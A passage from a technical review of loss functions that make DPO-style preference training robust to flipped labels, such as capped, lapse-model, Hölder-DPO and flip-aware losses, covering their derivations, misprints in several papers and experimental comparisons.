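Another danger is that robust DPO's loss has no lower limit, because it is roughly −εz/(1 − 2ε) for large positive margins z. If a developer assumes 10% flips but only 8% of the votes on a pair are contrary, the total loss keeps falling as the margin rises, so it has no minimum. The problem is worse in datasets with one label per pair, because a network flexible enough to fit each recorded label separately can lower the loss indefinitely on correct and flipped labels alike.

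Several papers misprint these formulas, so they are worth checking before copying. *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) first gives the structure of robust DPO correctly, but prints the same loss L in both terms when applying it to a method that scores responses segment by segment. The formula then becomes [(1 − ε)L − εL]/(1 − 2ε), which equals L, so the correction disappears. Afzali and colleagues swap ε and 1 − ε in conservative DPO, which, taken literally, would train the model towards the rejected response. Fujisawa and colleagues print a minus sign where conservative DPO has a plus, which turns it into robust DPO without the denominator. They also put a logistic function inside IPO's square, though their limits for both methods are right. The code behind these papers may not have the same errors. A simple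 test catches most of the misprints; for robust DPO, averaging the loss over correct and flipped labels must give back −log p.

### What "distributionally robust" means

Dr. DPO (distributionally robustifying DPO) replaces the average of the losses with

−β′ log(average of p^(1/β′)),

where β′ is a positive constant separate from DPO's β. Its gradient multiplies each judgement's logistic weight by p^(1/β′), divided by the average of p^(1/β′) over the data. Judgements that the model considers likely gain weight, and unlikely ones lose it.

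Fujisawa and colleagues class Dr. DPO as not redescending, but this seems to follow from how they define the average. Their influence function averages over the flipped pairs only. If all of those become extreme together, the numerator and denominator of a pair's weight shrink together, so the weight does not vanish. Dr. DPO's objective averages over all the data, and the correct judgements keep the denominator well above zero, so a flipped pair's weight falls to zero as its margin becomes more negative.

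Dr. DPO is closely related to capping. Its objective is −β′ times the log of the average of p^(1/β′), so minimising it maximises that average. Minimising the capped loss (1 − p^q)/q with q = 1/β′ does the same. Over a whole dataset, the two methods therefore have the same best fit, with t = 1 + 1/β′. At β′ = 1, this is the best fit under the sigmoid loss.

The equivalence does not hold when training computes the average over small batches. With a batch of one, the power and the logarithm cancel, and Dr. DPO is ordinary DPO. With a batch of two and β′ = 1, a flipped pair with a margin of −6 has a weight of about 0.005 if the other pair is correct with a margin of +6. If both pairs are flipped with margins of −6, each keeps its full weight of 0.998. At a noise rate of 30%, three in ten flipped pairs would share a batch of two with another flipped pair. This matters in practice because Kim,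 Verma and colleagues (2025) compared their method with Dr. DPO at a batch size of two in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*.

Distributionally robust optimisation usually means preparing for the worst plausible version of the data, which gives more weight to judgements with high losses. Dr. DPO gives those judgements less weight. DPO-PRO, a method from Kim and colleagues, follows the usual meaning. It starts from an estimate of how many people prefer each response, then shifts that estimate, within set limits, in whichever direction raises the loss most.

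For a flipped pair, that direction is towards the wrong label. Suppose a developer softens each recorded label to 90% and sets ρ, which controls the size of the shift, to 0.1, one of the values Kim and colleagues tested. When the model disagrees with the label, DPO-PRO raises the 90% to 99.5%, so the gradient weight has a limit of 0.995, compared with 0.9 for conservative DPO with ε = 0.1. When the model agrees with the label, DPO-PRO lowers the 90% to 80.5%, which discourages overconfidence. If the developer does not soften the labels and each pair has a single vote, DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. It therefore protects against overconfidence where opinion is divided, but not against a single label that is plainly wrong.

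### Hölder-DPO step by step

Fujisawa and colleagues designed Hölder-DPO so that the influence of a flipped pair would vanish. They start by rewriting DPO as the minimisation of a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If P is the distribution of the recorded data and Q is what the model predicts, the divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = E_P[log P] − E_P[log Q],

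where E_P means the average over the data. The first term does not depend on the model. The second, with its minus sign, is the average of −log p, the DPO loss. So DPO trains the model to reproduce the recorded choices, flipped ones included, and the logarithm makes it very costly to give a recorded choice almost no probability.

The next step replaces the KL divergence with a member of another family, the Hölder divergences, which have a parameter γ above zero. Fujisawa and colleagues choose the density power divergence, partly because it also lets them estimate the share of flipped labels. Leaving out a term that depends only on the data, it is

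S = −(1 + γ)E_P[Q^γ] + γ∫Q^(1+γ).

The data enter only through the average of Q^γ. A power of a probability stays between 0 and 1, whereas its logarithm can fall without limit, so no single judgement can dominate. The integral stops the model from simply raising its predictions everywhere. Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero at each point gives

−γ(1 + γ)PQ^(γ−1) + γ(1 + γ)Q^γ = 0,

or Q = P. On clean data, a model flexible enough to match P would thus reach the same answer as with the KL divergence.

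The slope of p^γ with respect to the margin is γp^γ(1 − p). Apart from constants, the part of the influence function that depends on a flipped pair is therefore the ordinary DPO gradient multiplied by p^γ. With γ = 2, the value Fujisawa and colleagues use in their main experiments, a flipped pair at a margin of −6 has a weight of 0.000006, compared with 0.998 under DPO.

The capping transformation produces the same factor. Its gradient weight is p^(t−1)(1 − p), so γ corresponds to t − 1, and γ = 2 corresponds to t = 3, which caps the loss at ½. One derivation starts from a divergence between distributions and the other from a logarithm that levels off, but both lead to losses that reduce the influence of an implausible label in the same way.

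Hölder-DPO trains with a slightly different loss from the one in the theorem. The theorem's integral runs over all possible data, which makes it intractable, so Fujisawa and colleagues replace it with an average over the recorded judgements, which they call a coarse approximation. Each judgement then contributes −(1 + γ)p^γ + γp^(1+γ). The table lists this plus 1, so that a perfect fit has a loss of zero. The gradient weight becomes γ(1 + γ)p^γ(1 − p)². The extra factor of 1 − p barely changes the weight of a badly violated label, but it reduces the weight of judgements that the model already fits well.

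At γ = 2, the paper's usual setting, this loss is 1 − 3p² + 2p³. Replacing p with 1 − p gives 3p² − 2p³, and the two always add up to 1. Hölder-DPO is therefore a symmetric loss at this setting, and the guarantee against random flips applies to it directly. But like other symmetric losses, it does not train the model to match the recorded probabilities, even though the derivation started from that goal.

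The proof that the influence vanishes also relies on a lemma whose conclusion does not follow. Setting the gradient of the divergence to zero makes two terms sum to zero, and the lemma concludes that each term is zero, but two nonzero terms can cancel. Without the lemma, the influence may settle at a constant that does not depend on the content of the flipped pair. The training loss avoids this problem because it is a plain average over judgements, so under it the influence does fall to zero when the gradients of the log-probabilities are bounded.

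Fujisawa and colleagues also assume that the true model would give flipped labels very low probabilities, so the result says little about mislabelled near-ties.

### Was Hölder-DPO the first redescending objective?

Fujisawa and colleagues state that no existing alignment method is redescending and present Hölder-DPO as the first method proven to be. They analyse DPO, IPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO and Dr. DPO. Their claim holds for the first four, but Dr. DPO's gradient suggests that it redescends when the average is taken over the full dataset.

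The general claim is also too broad because other losses have this property. The sigmoid loss, which SymPO used in the same year, has a weight of p(1 − p), which also vanishes. t-ETE had a redescending loss for triplets in 2016. Hölder-DPO may well be the first DPO variant developed with the aim of proving this property, but that is a narrower achievement.

The column headed "bounded" in the comparison table shows whether the influence of a flipped pair is bounded, not whether the loss is. DPO therefore has a tick, although its logistic loss has no upper limit.

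### Modelling raters' lapses

An older approach leaves the logarithm alone and changes the model of the rater. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on the assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time. A random answer picks either option with equal probability, so the predicted probability of a recorded choice is

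0.9p + 0.05.

The probability of the recorded choice never falls below 0.05, however unlikely the choice is under the model. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it cannot exceed −log 0.05, or about 3.0. The model assumes that moments of inattention, which psychologists call lapses, are as common on easy pairs as on close ones.

Because half of all random answers are right by luck, answering at random 10% of the time is equivalent to flipping 5% of the labels. For a general noise rate, the probability of the recorded choice is

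(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε,

and the cap is −log ε. The gradient weight has a natural interpretation. It is the logistic weight, 1 − p, multiplied by

(1 − 2ε)p/[(1 − 2ε)p + ε],

which by Bayes' rule is the probability that the rater was not answering at random. With ε = 0.05 and a margin of −6, that probability is about 4%, so the judgement keeps about 4% of its logistic weight. As the margin becomes more negative, the weight falls to zero. Reward modelling thus had a capped and redescending loss eight years before Hölder-DPO, and the DPO margin can replace the reward margin in it without any other change.

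Setting t to 1.33 in the capping transformation gives a ceiling of about 3.0, the same as in the lapse model with 10% random answers, but the two reduce weights differently. At a margin of −2, the lapse model keeps a weight of 0.60 and the capping transformation 0.43. At −6, the weights are 0.04 and 0.13. The lapse model therefore gives more weight to moderate disagreement, which could be honest, and less to extreme disagreement.

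### How conservative DPO loses the cap

Conservative DPO follows from the same mixture with one extra step. Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, because the curve of the logarithm bends downwards. Applied to the lapse model, it gives

log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)] ≥ (1 − ε) log p + ε log(1 − p).

Negating both sides gives the lapse loss on the left and the conservative DPO loss on the right, so conservative DPO minimises an upper bound on the lapse loss.

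The bound is exact at p = 0.5, where both losses are 0.69 and have the same slope, so the two methods begin DPO training identically. They separate as the model becomes confident. With ε = 0.05, the losses are as follows:

| Margin | DPO | Conservative DPO | Lapse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 0.002 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −6 | 6.00 | 5.70 | 2.95 |
| −60 | 60.0 | 57.0 | 3.00 |

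Conservative DPO assumes the same noise rate as the lapse model but loses the cap because it takes logarithms before averaging. The lapse model averages the probabilities first, so the chance of a lapse keeps the average above zero even when p is very small, and an implausible label stops counting as strong evidence. In conservative DPO, the term (1 − ε) log p falls without limit as p approaches zero, so such a label still counts as strong evidence.

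Shashidhar and colleagues repeat an objection from the work on robust DPO that a loss based on the noisy probability is biased, because the log-odds of a noisy choice differ from those of a clean one. The value of the lapse loss is biased in this way, but if ε is right and the model is flexible enough, the expected loss is still lowest when p equals the true clean probability. Suppose 12% of the votes on a pair are contrary and ε is 0.1. The lapse model and robust DPO then both put the clean probability at 97.5%. If only 8% are contrary, both push the margin up without limit, but the lapse loss levels off while robust DPO's keeps falling. The lapse model thus makes the same correction on a single pair without increasing the influence of implausible labels.

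### A different noise rate for each pair

A single ε treats an easy pair and a confusing one as equally likely to have a flipped label. *When Human Preferences Flip*, from December 2025, proposes Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), which gives each pair x its own flip probability:

−log[(1 − ε_x)p + ε_x(1 − p)].

This is the lapse loss with a separate cap for every pair. The cap is 4.6 for a pair with ε_x = 0.01 and 1.2 for one with ε_x = 0.3. At ε_x = 0.5 the label carries no information, so the loss is constant and the pair has no effect on training. Above 0.5 the gradient changes sign, so training pushes the model towards the response the rater rejected.

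A logistic regression estimates ε_x from six numbers: the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities, and rewards under DPO's formula. Long responses tire raters, text to which the model assigns low probability is often hard to read, and responses with similar rewards are easy to confuse. Swapping the two responses changes none of the six numbers. After a warm-up phase, training alternates between updating this regression and updating the language model.

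Replacing ε_x with 1 − ε_x and p with 1 − p leaves the loss unchanged. When both are estimated, a model that reversed every preference and estimated that most labels were wrong could therefore fit the data as well as the intended one. Only the starting point and the warm-up steer training away from that solution. The warm-up fits the flip probabilities first, using what the language model has already learned. It relies on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels.

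Two of the six numbers also come from the model's own rewards, so an early mistake in those rewards can affect the estimate of which labels are wrong. With a fixed cap on the loss, the model can fail to learn from a correct label that it rates as unlikely, but FA-DPO can train the model against that label.

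## What have experiments with capped losses found?

In most experiments with capped losses, researchers take comparisons whose labels they trust, reverse a known share of the labels, train a model on the result and test it on labels they left unchanged. When the reversals are random, capped losses usually do better than the logistic loss, by a large margin on small artificial tasks and by a few percentage points on language models. When the reversals follow a pattern, capped losses can do no better than the logistic loss, or even worse.

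### Triplets with reversed answers

Amid and colleagues tested t-ETE on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and 800 photographs from MIT Scenes. They generated 100 triplets for each image by computer, taking the similar image from its 20 nearest neighbours and the dissimilar one from far away. They reversed a randomly chosen share of the triplets, fitted the embedding and counted how many triplets it satisfied in a fresh, unreversed set. t-ETE's accuracy hardly changed until more than 15% of the triplets were wrong. GNMDS, CKL, STE and t-STE, which have no cap, got worse with even a little noise. On a map of 6,000 digits with 20% of the triplets reversed, t-STE no longer produced recognisable groups, while t-ETE's map looked much as it had without noise.

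This test suits a cap well. In a reversed triplet, a digit is labelled as more similar to a distant image than to one of its closest neighbours, so a reasonable embedding gives the triplet a very low probability. The test contains no mislabelled near-ties, which a cap does little to protect against.

Correct triplets were also plentiful. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Less but Better*, cite a result that the number of comparisons needed for a good embedding of n objects in p dimensions grows in proportion to pn log n. For 1,000 digits on a two-dimensional map, pn log n is about 14,000, and Amid and colleagues had 100,000 triplets. The result does not give the constant of proportionality, but each digit probably had many correct triplets to fix its position. Ma and colleagues worked on the opposite problem, too few comparisons, and their loss has no cap.

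Amid and colleagues also used triplets from people. On the music data, the nearest-neighbour error, which measures how often an artist's closest neighbour on the map is a poor match, was 0.52 with t-ETE and 0.63 with t-STE. This result is valuable because the inconsistencies came from the raters themselves, but it is a single comparison with no estimate of spread. On a set of food pictures, three groups of dishes stood out with t-ETE and none with t-STE, though that comparison was by eye.

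A later experiment illustrates how a small share of wrong labels can leave a capped triplet loss with few clean triplets to learn from. Zabihzadeh, Tuama and Karami-Mollaee (2020), in *Low-Rank Robust Online Distance/Similarity Learning based on the Rescaled Hinge Loss*, replaced the hinge loss h with a multiple of 1 − e^(−ηh), which levels off as h grows. This multiplies each triplet's weight by e^(−ηh), up to a constant factor. They mislabelled 10% of 178 wines from three classes and used a standard program to build triplets from the labels. Of the 413 triplets, 282 (68%) contained a mislabelled wine, because the program looks for wines that lie close together but have different labels, and a mislabelled wine has a different label from many of its neighbours.

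The faulty triplets had an average hinge loss of 0.96 and the sound ones 0.85. With η = 3, a value Zabihzadeh and colleagues used, a triplet at 0.96 keeps 72% of the weight of one at 0.85, so the cap barely distinguishes them. They then compared each wine with cluster centres instead of individual wines. Only 35 of the resulting 140 triplets were faulty, with average losses of 1.67 for faulty triplets and 0.39 for sound ones. At those losses, a faulty triplet has about 2% of the weight of a sound one.

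Zabihzadeh and colleagues report that their full method beat competing methods by a large margin under label noise. But the competing methods built triplets differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the capped loss.

### Learning which digit is larger

Nishimori and colleagues built an artificial preference task from pairs of MNIST digits. They used each digit's value as its true reward and sampled the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, so an image of a 7 usually beats an image of a 4. They flipped some labels at random, trained a small image network on 10,000 pairs and measured how often it scored the larger digit higher. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

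| Added flips | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 92.2 | 91.2 |
| 10% | 80.8 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| 20% | 73.9 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| 30% | 66.2 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| 40% | 58.3 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 70.8 | 68.8 |

When 30% of the labels are flipped, models trained with the sigmoid loss are 14.7 points more accurate than those trained with the logistic loss, and models trained with the ramp loss are 16.0 points more accurate. The 1.3-point difference between sigmoid and ramp is too small to matter, since the sigmoid runs had a standard deviation of 3.0 points.

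The labels are noisier than these flip rates because the Bradley–Terry draws already introduce errors. They pick the smaller digit 27% of the time when the digits differ by one and 12% when they differ by two. Over all pairs of different digits, about 8.6% of the labels disagree with the true order before any flips are added. Adding 30% flips raises that share to about 33%.

The unhinged loss helps to separate the effects of symmetry and capping. Random flips cannot change its expected minimum, and its accuracy falls by only 7.7 points as the rate of added flips rises from 0 to 30%. But its accuracy without added flips is so low that it stays below the logistic loss until the flip rate reaches 20%. The ramp loss is half the unhinged loss between margins of −1 and 1, and flat outside that range. The flat ends therefore account for the whole difference in accuracy between the two, which is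 12.2 points at 30% flips. Protection against flipped labels does not explain most of this difference, because it is 14.5 points even without added flips. The flat end at large positive margins probably matters a great deal, since the unhinged loss keeps increasing the margins of pairs that the network already ranks correctly.

### Language models with random flips

For language models, Nishimori and colleagues took 20,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback, labelled by GPT-4, and Anthropic HH, labelled by people. They trained Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with β = 0.1. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the model's responses to 1,024 test prompts were more helpful than reference responses. The table gives the win rates in per cent. The ROPO results use only its loss, without its filtering and rejection sampling.

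| Method | UltraFeedback, 0% flips | 30% | 40% | Anthropic HH, 0% flips | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 | 84.5 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Conservative DPO | 60.2 | 55.4 | 54.4 | 84.3 | 80.6 | 79.7 |
| Robust DPO | 60.4 | 56.6 | 55.2 | 84.4 | 81.0 | 79.7 |
| ROPO | 62.9 | 61.0 | 58.4 | 86.3 | 82.8 | 81.2 |
| Ramp | 61.2 | 60.6 | 59.5 | 85.5 | 82.4 | 79.7 |
| Sigmoid | 63.3 | 62.8 | 60.7 | 85.8 | 83.9 | 82.1 |

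With 40% of the comparisons flipped, the sigmoid loss beats DPO by 5.2 points on UltraFeedback and 2.5 on Anthropic HH. The ramp loss beats DPO by 4.0 points on UltraFeedback but by only 0.1 on Anthropic HH. ROPO, which is not capped, performs close to the sigmoid loss. This is unsurprising, because with the settings Nishimori and colleagues chose, ROPO's sigmoid part has 14 times the weight of its logistic part.

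Without added flips, the sigmoid loss already leads by 3.0 points on UltraFeedback and 1.3 on Anthropic HH. The flips widen these leads by 2.2 and 1.2 points. If the samples are independent, the standard deviations in the paper imply a standard error of about 0.8 for each increase, so the increase on Anthropic HH could be chance.

Those standard deviations come from generating responses with ten random seeds, so they do not measure how much the results would vary if the models were retrained. In the first column, where ε is zero, conservative and robust DPO are identical to DPO, and the three scores differ by at most 0.2 points on either dataset. This suggests that either training varies little or the three runs shared a random seed.

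The comparison with robust DPO may be flawed. Robust DPO did no better than DPO, even though Nishimori and colleagues gave it the true noise rate, which should favour it. The formula in their appendix has a minus sign where robust DPO needs a plus, which makes it conservative DPO multiplied by a constant. Their formula for conservative DPO also wrongly swaps ε and 1 − ε. With no flips, that version would train the model towards the rejected responses, which a score of 84.3% rules out. The code for conservative DPO must therefore differ from the printed formula, and the code for robust DPO may or may not.

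### Why the gain shrinks from digits to dialogue

The sigmoid loss scored 14.7 points higher than the logistic loss on digits at 30% flips, but only 5.8 points higher on UltraFeedback and 2.4 on Anthropic HH. The gains were smaller mainly because flips did much less damage to the language models. The next table shows how many points each loss dropped from its own score without added flips.

| Task | Flips | Drop with logistic loss | Drop with sigmoid loss | Share of the drop avoided |
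|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30% | 23.6 | 10.3 | 56% |
| Digits | 40% | 31.5 | 22.4 | 29% |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 3.3 | 0.5 | 85% |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 4.8 | 2.6 | 46% |
| Anthropic HH | 30% | 3.0 | 1.9 | 37% |
| Anthropic HH | 40% | 4.9 | 3.7 | 24% |

Measured this way, the sigmoid loss is about as effective on language models as on digits. The percentages for language models are rough because each is one small number divided by another. DPO lost at most about five points on language models, so no loss function could have recovered more than that.

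Training length probably explains much of the difference in damage. The digit network trained on every pair 100 times, so it had many chances to memorise flipped labels. The language model's preference training used each pair once, so there were no later passes in which it could fit a flipped label more closely.

The margins probably differed too. The digit network could give an image any score from −20 to 20, whereas DPO margins with β = 0.1 stay small unless the log-probability ratios move far apart. The choice of loss matters little at small margins. At ±0.5, for example, one flipped judgement offsets only 1.6 correct ones even under the logistic loss. Nishimori and colleagues do not report the margins their language models reached, so this explanation is a conjecture.

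The two tasks also use different measures. Accuracy on digits directly measures whether the network learned the right order, and a network that learned nothing would score 50%. A win rate also reflects what the language model could do before preference training. Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct could already write helpful responses, and one pass of training on bad preference labels erases little of that ability.

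### Hölder-DPO on clear-cut pairs

Fujisawa and colleagues trained for three passes on data that make flipped labels easy to recognise, and found larger benefits from a redescending loss. In their first experiment, GPT2-large continued the openings of film reviews, and scores from the sentiment classifier SiEBERT determined which continuation was more positive. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which left 10,000 for training, and flipped 10% to 40% of the labels at random. Hölder-DPO had the highest average sentiment score at every noise level, ahead of DPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO and Dr. DPO. It also kept improving after the other methods had stopped early in training.

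SiEBERT both labelled the pairs and scored the results, so the experiment has a known right answer, and labelling and scoring follow the same standard. But removing the near-ties made the task easier for a loss that relies on flipped labels looking implausible.

Fujisawa and colleagues also varied γ. A judgement's weight is proportional to p^γ(1 − p)². Setting the derivative of its logarithm with respect to the margin to zero gives γ(1 − p) = 2p, so the weight is greatest at p = γ/(γ + 2). The scores below are for 40% flips.

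| γ | Average sentiment score | Probability with the greatest weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.942 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.945 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.956 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.947 | 0.80 |

The best setting, γ = 6, puts the most weight on pairs where the model already gives the recorded choice a 75% chance. A pair with a margin of −1 gets only 2% of that weight. With so many wrong labels, the model did best when training almost ignored labels it rated as somewhat unlikely and reinforced what it had already learned. This depends on what the model learns early being right. It probably was for sentiment, because the labels were flipped at random and the remaining pairs were clear.

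The second experiment used Golden HH, a version of Anthropic HH in which GPT-4 wrote replacements for low-quality preferred responses. Hölder-DPO had the highest win rate with two small models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2. With Phi-2, it was the only method to win more than half of its comparisons against the GPT-4 responses, as judged by GPT-4. The pairs in Golden HH are very easy to tell apart. In a separate study, *When Human Preferences Flip*, a one-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary DPO ranked 98.9% of the unflipped test pairs correctly. A flipped label in this dataset contradicts an obvious difference between the responses, so it is unusually easy for a redescending loss to pick out.

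The largest models that Fujisawa and colleagues trained had 8 and 12 billion parameters. They used OASST1, a set of conversations in 35 languages, and flipped 40% of the labels. To fit the models on one graphics processor, they compressed the weights and trained only a small number of added parameters. GPT-4 judged the responses, and the win rates below are in per cent.

| Model | DPO | Robust DPO | Dr. DPO | Hölder-DPO |
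|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 58.0 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 63.1 |
| NeMo-12B | 60.2 | 59.9 | 62.0 | 64.7 |

On OASST1, Hölder-DPO gained 5.1 points over DPO with the smaller model and 4.5 with the larger one. These results have no error bars. They also have no matching runs without flips, so they can't show whether the gains came from resistance to flips. A new loss can improve the win rate for other reasons, as the sigmoid loss did on unflipped UltraFeedback labels.

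Fujisawa and colleagues did not compare Hölder-DPO with the plain sigmoid loss or the lapse model, and Nishimori and colleagues did not compare their losses with Hölder-DPO. Both sets of experiments support redescending losses in general but give no reason to prefer one over another.

### Flips that follow a pattern

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random label flips with flips that depend on response length. They trained Pythia-2.8B, an open research model, on Anthropic HH. For the length-dependent flips, they chose labels so that the data favoured shorter responses. At each step, their method, GAPO, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the batch's average margin, and gives less weight to pairs whose margins fall furthest. It does not cap the loss on the margin. They did not test a loss with a fixed cap, but they did test Dr.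 DPO, which has the same best fit as a capped loss when its average covers the whole dataset. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Flip rate | DPO, random | Dr. DPO, random | GAPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
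| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

When labels are flipped at random, Dr. DPO outperforms DPO at every flip rate. When the flips depend on length, Dr. DPO is 10.4 points ahead at a flip rate of 10% but 5.1 points behind at 20%, and it does worse than guessing at rates of 20% and above.

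The result may reverse so sharply because extra flips make brevity a better predictor of the labels than quality. Suppose that raters originally preferred the longer response in half the pairs, and that all the flips fall on those pairs. Flipping 10% of all labels then makes the shorter response the recorded favourite in 60% of pairs, and flipping 20% makes it the favourite in 70%. On unflipped data, these models rank about 65% of test pairs correctly, so what they can learn about quality explains more labels than brevity does at 10%, but fewer at 20%. The flipped labels therefore look implausible at 10%, but at 20% the correct labels that favour longer responses look like the errors, and a method that discounts implausible labels discounts them. DPO gives those labels full weight, which may be why it stays slightly above 50%.

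The individual numbers are less reliable than the overall pattern. For example, DPO's accuracy under length-dependent flips is lower at a 10% flip rate than at 20%, which is hard to explain except as variation between runs.

GAPO reduces the weight of flipped labels far less than a cap would. In a run with 20% random flips, the flipped pairs had on average 16.9% less weight than the others at the end of training. But under random flips, GAPO's accuracy is at most one point above Dr. DPO's. Cho and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with 20% random flips, using AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark that corrects win rates for response length. GAPO scored 27.8%, Dr. DPO 27.4% and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, 25.1%. Without flips, GAPO scored 35.7% and SimPO 32.1%. The flips lowered GAPO's score by 7.9 points and SimPO's by 7.0, so GAPO's lead in the noisy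 test is not evidence that it resists noise better than SimPO.

*When Human Preferences Flip* also used label flips that depend on the pair. A randomly initialised formula scored each pair on features such as length, and the label was reversed if the score passed a threshold, so pairs with similar features tended to be flipped together. The comparison includes ROPO, whose loss is partly the sigmoid loss, and FA-DPO, which estimates a flip probability, and hence a cap, for each pair. The table gives ranking accuracy, in per cent, on unflipped test pairs.

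| Model and data | Flips | DPO | ROPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 58.6 | 58.9 | 69.8 |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9 | 54.1 | 70.8 |
| Pythia-1B, Golden HH | 20% | 83.5 | 82.9 | 98.1 |
| Pythia-1B, Golden HH | 40% | 58.6 | 62.0 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 65.0 | 66.6 | 78.9 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 62.1 | 64.4 | 78.5 |

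ROPO is at most 3.4 points better than DPO. FA-DPO performs almost as well with the flips as without them, but the test was favourable to it. The researchers chose the flips with a logistic model of each pair's features, and FA-DPO estimates the flip probability with the same kind of model. They limited FA-DPO's estimate to length features to imitate the mismatch a real project would face, but length also helped determine the flips.

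The shape of FA-DPO's loss seems to contribute little by itself. With 20% of the comparisons in Golden HH flipped, FA-DPO's accuracy was 77.0% to 85.0% without the warm-up phase, compared with 83.5% for DPO. With the warm-up, it was 96.8% to 98.6%. The study does not include a run with the same loss and one fixed flip probability, which would have measured the effect of the cap directly.

In the same study, DPO and ROPO both ranked about 93% of test pairs correctly on Golden HH with 10% flips, but DPO's responses beat those of the model before preference training only 34% of the time, compared with 81% for ROPO's. A partly sigmoid loss may thus protect the quality of the text even when it does not improve the ranking. The larger models did not show the same benefit. At 40% flips on UltraFeedback, ROPO's win rate was one point above DPO's with Mistral-7B and six points below it with Llama-3.1-8B.

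Win rates can also rise as the learned preferences get worse. When the flip rate on UltraFeedback went from 20% to 30%, the win rate of Pythia-1B trained with DPO rose from 56% to 65%, while its ranking accuracy fell from 59% to 55%. A good win rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the right preferences from noisy labels.

### Raters' own errors and larger models

Results without added flips give some idea of how well capped losses cope with raters' own errors. Anthropic HH is the best dataset for this, since estimates of its noise rate run from about a quarter to 39%. In the experiment by Nishimori and colleagues, the sigmoid loss led DPO by 1.3 points on Anthropic HH's original labels and by 3.0 points on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. If the lead came mainly from resistance to human error, it would probably be larger on Anthropic HH, although win rates of around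 85% leave less room for improvement there.

In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, Dr. DPO ranked 66.2% of Anthropic HH test pairs correctly, compared with 63.3% for DPO. The test labels presumably contain errors too. If a quarter of them were wrong at random, the 2.9-point lead would correspond to 5.8 points against correct labels. If the errors reflect a shared bias, however, a model can gain accuracy on this test by learning the bias. Fujisawa and colleagues also trained on the original Anthropic HH labels in an experiment on cleaning the data.

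For a direct test, researchers would need a trusted second set of labels for pairs that ordinary raters had judged. They would train on the ordinary labels, leaving the raters' errors in place, and test against the trusted ones. None of the language-model experiments above does this. Their results also depend on language models as judges, except for those from the sentiment classifier and the ranking tests. In the UltraFeedback experiment by Nishimori and colleagues, GPT-4 supplied the labels and a related model judged the responses, so a high win rate may partly reflect similarities in how the two models judge responses.

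The models tested have 0.8 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and it is unclear how the benefit of a cap changes with size. *When Human Preferences Flip* reports that DPO trained with 40% of labels flipped ranked 65.0% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly on Llama-3.1-8B and 51.9% on Pythia-1B. If flipped labels reduce accuracy less in stronger models, a capped loss has less accuracy to recover. But larger networks can memorise individual labels more easily, which would make a cap more useful when training makes several passes over the data.

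All the language-model experiments train the policy directly on pairs, as DPO does, rather than training a separate reward model with a capped loss and then optimising a language model against it. Optimising against a reward model could magnify its small errors, because the language model learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. A few points of ranking accuracy might therefore matter more in RLHF than the DPO results suggest.

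## Is it better to filter the labels than to cap the loss?

Filtering is better when it uses information that the model being trained lacks, such as who gave each label or how other raters judged the same pair. A cap depends only on how far the model's prediction is from the label, so it needs no extra data. A label discounted by the cap can also count again if the model's prediction changes, whereas a filter run once before training removes labels permanently. The two methods work well together, because a model trained with a capped loss can help find the labels worth deleting.

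### Why a cutoff in the loss is a filter

Suppose a loss ℓ follows the logistic curve up to a threshold λ and stays at λ from there on, so that judgements beyond the threshold have no gradient. Zhang and Sabuncu showed that this amounts to filtering. Give each judgement i a weight w_i, which is 1 if training keeps it and 0 if training drops it. Then

Σ min(ℓ_i, λ) = the smallest value, over all choices of w, of Σ [w_i ℓ_i + (1 − w_i)λ].

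Dropping a judgement replaces its loss with λ, so it lowers the total only if that loss is above λ. Fitting a model with the truncated loss is therefore the same as choosing the model and which judgements to drop together, and the dropped judgements change as the losses change.

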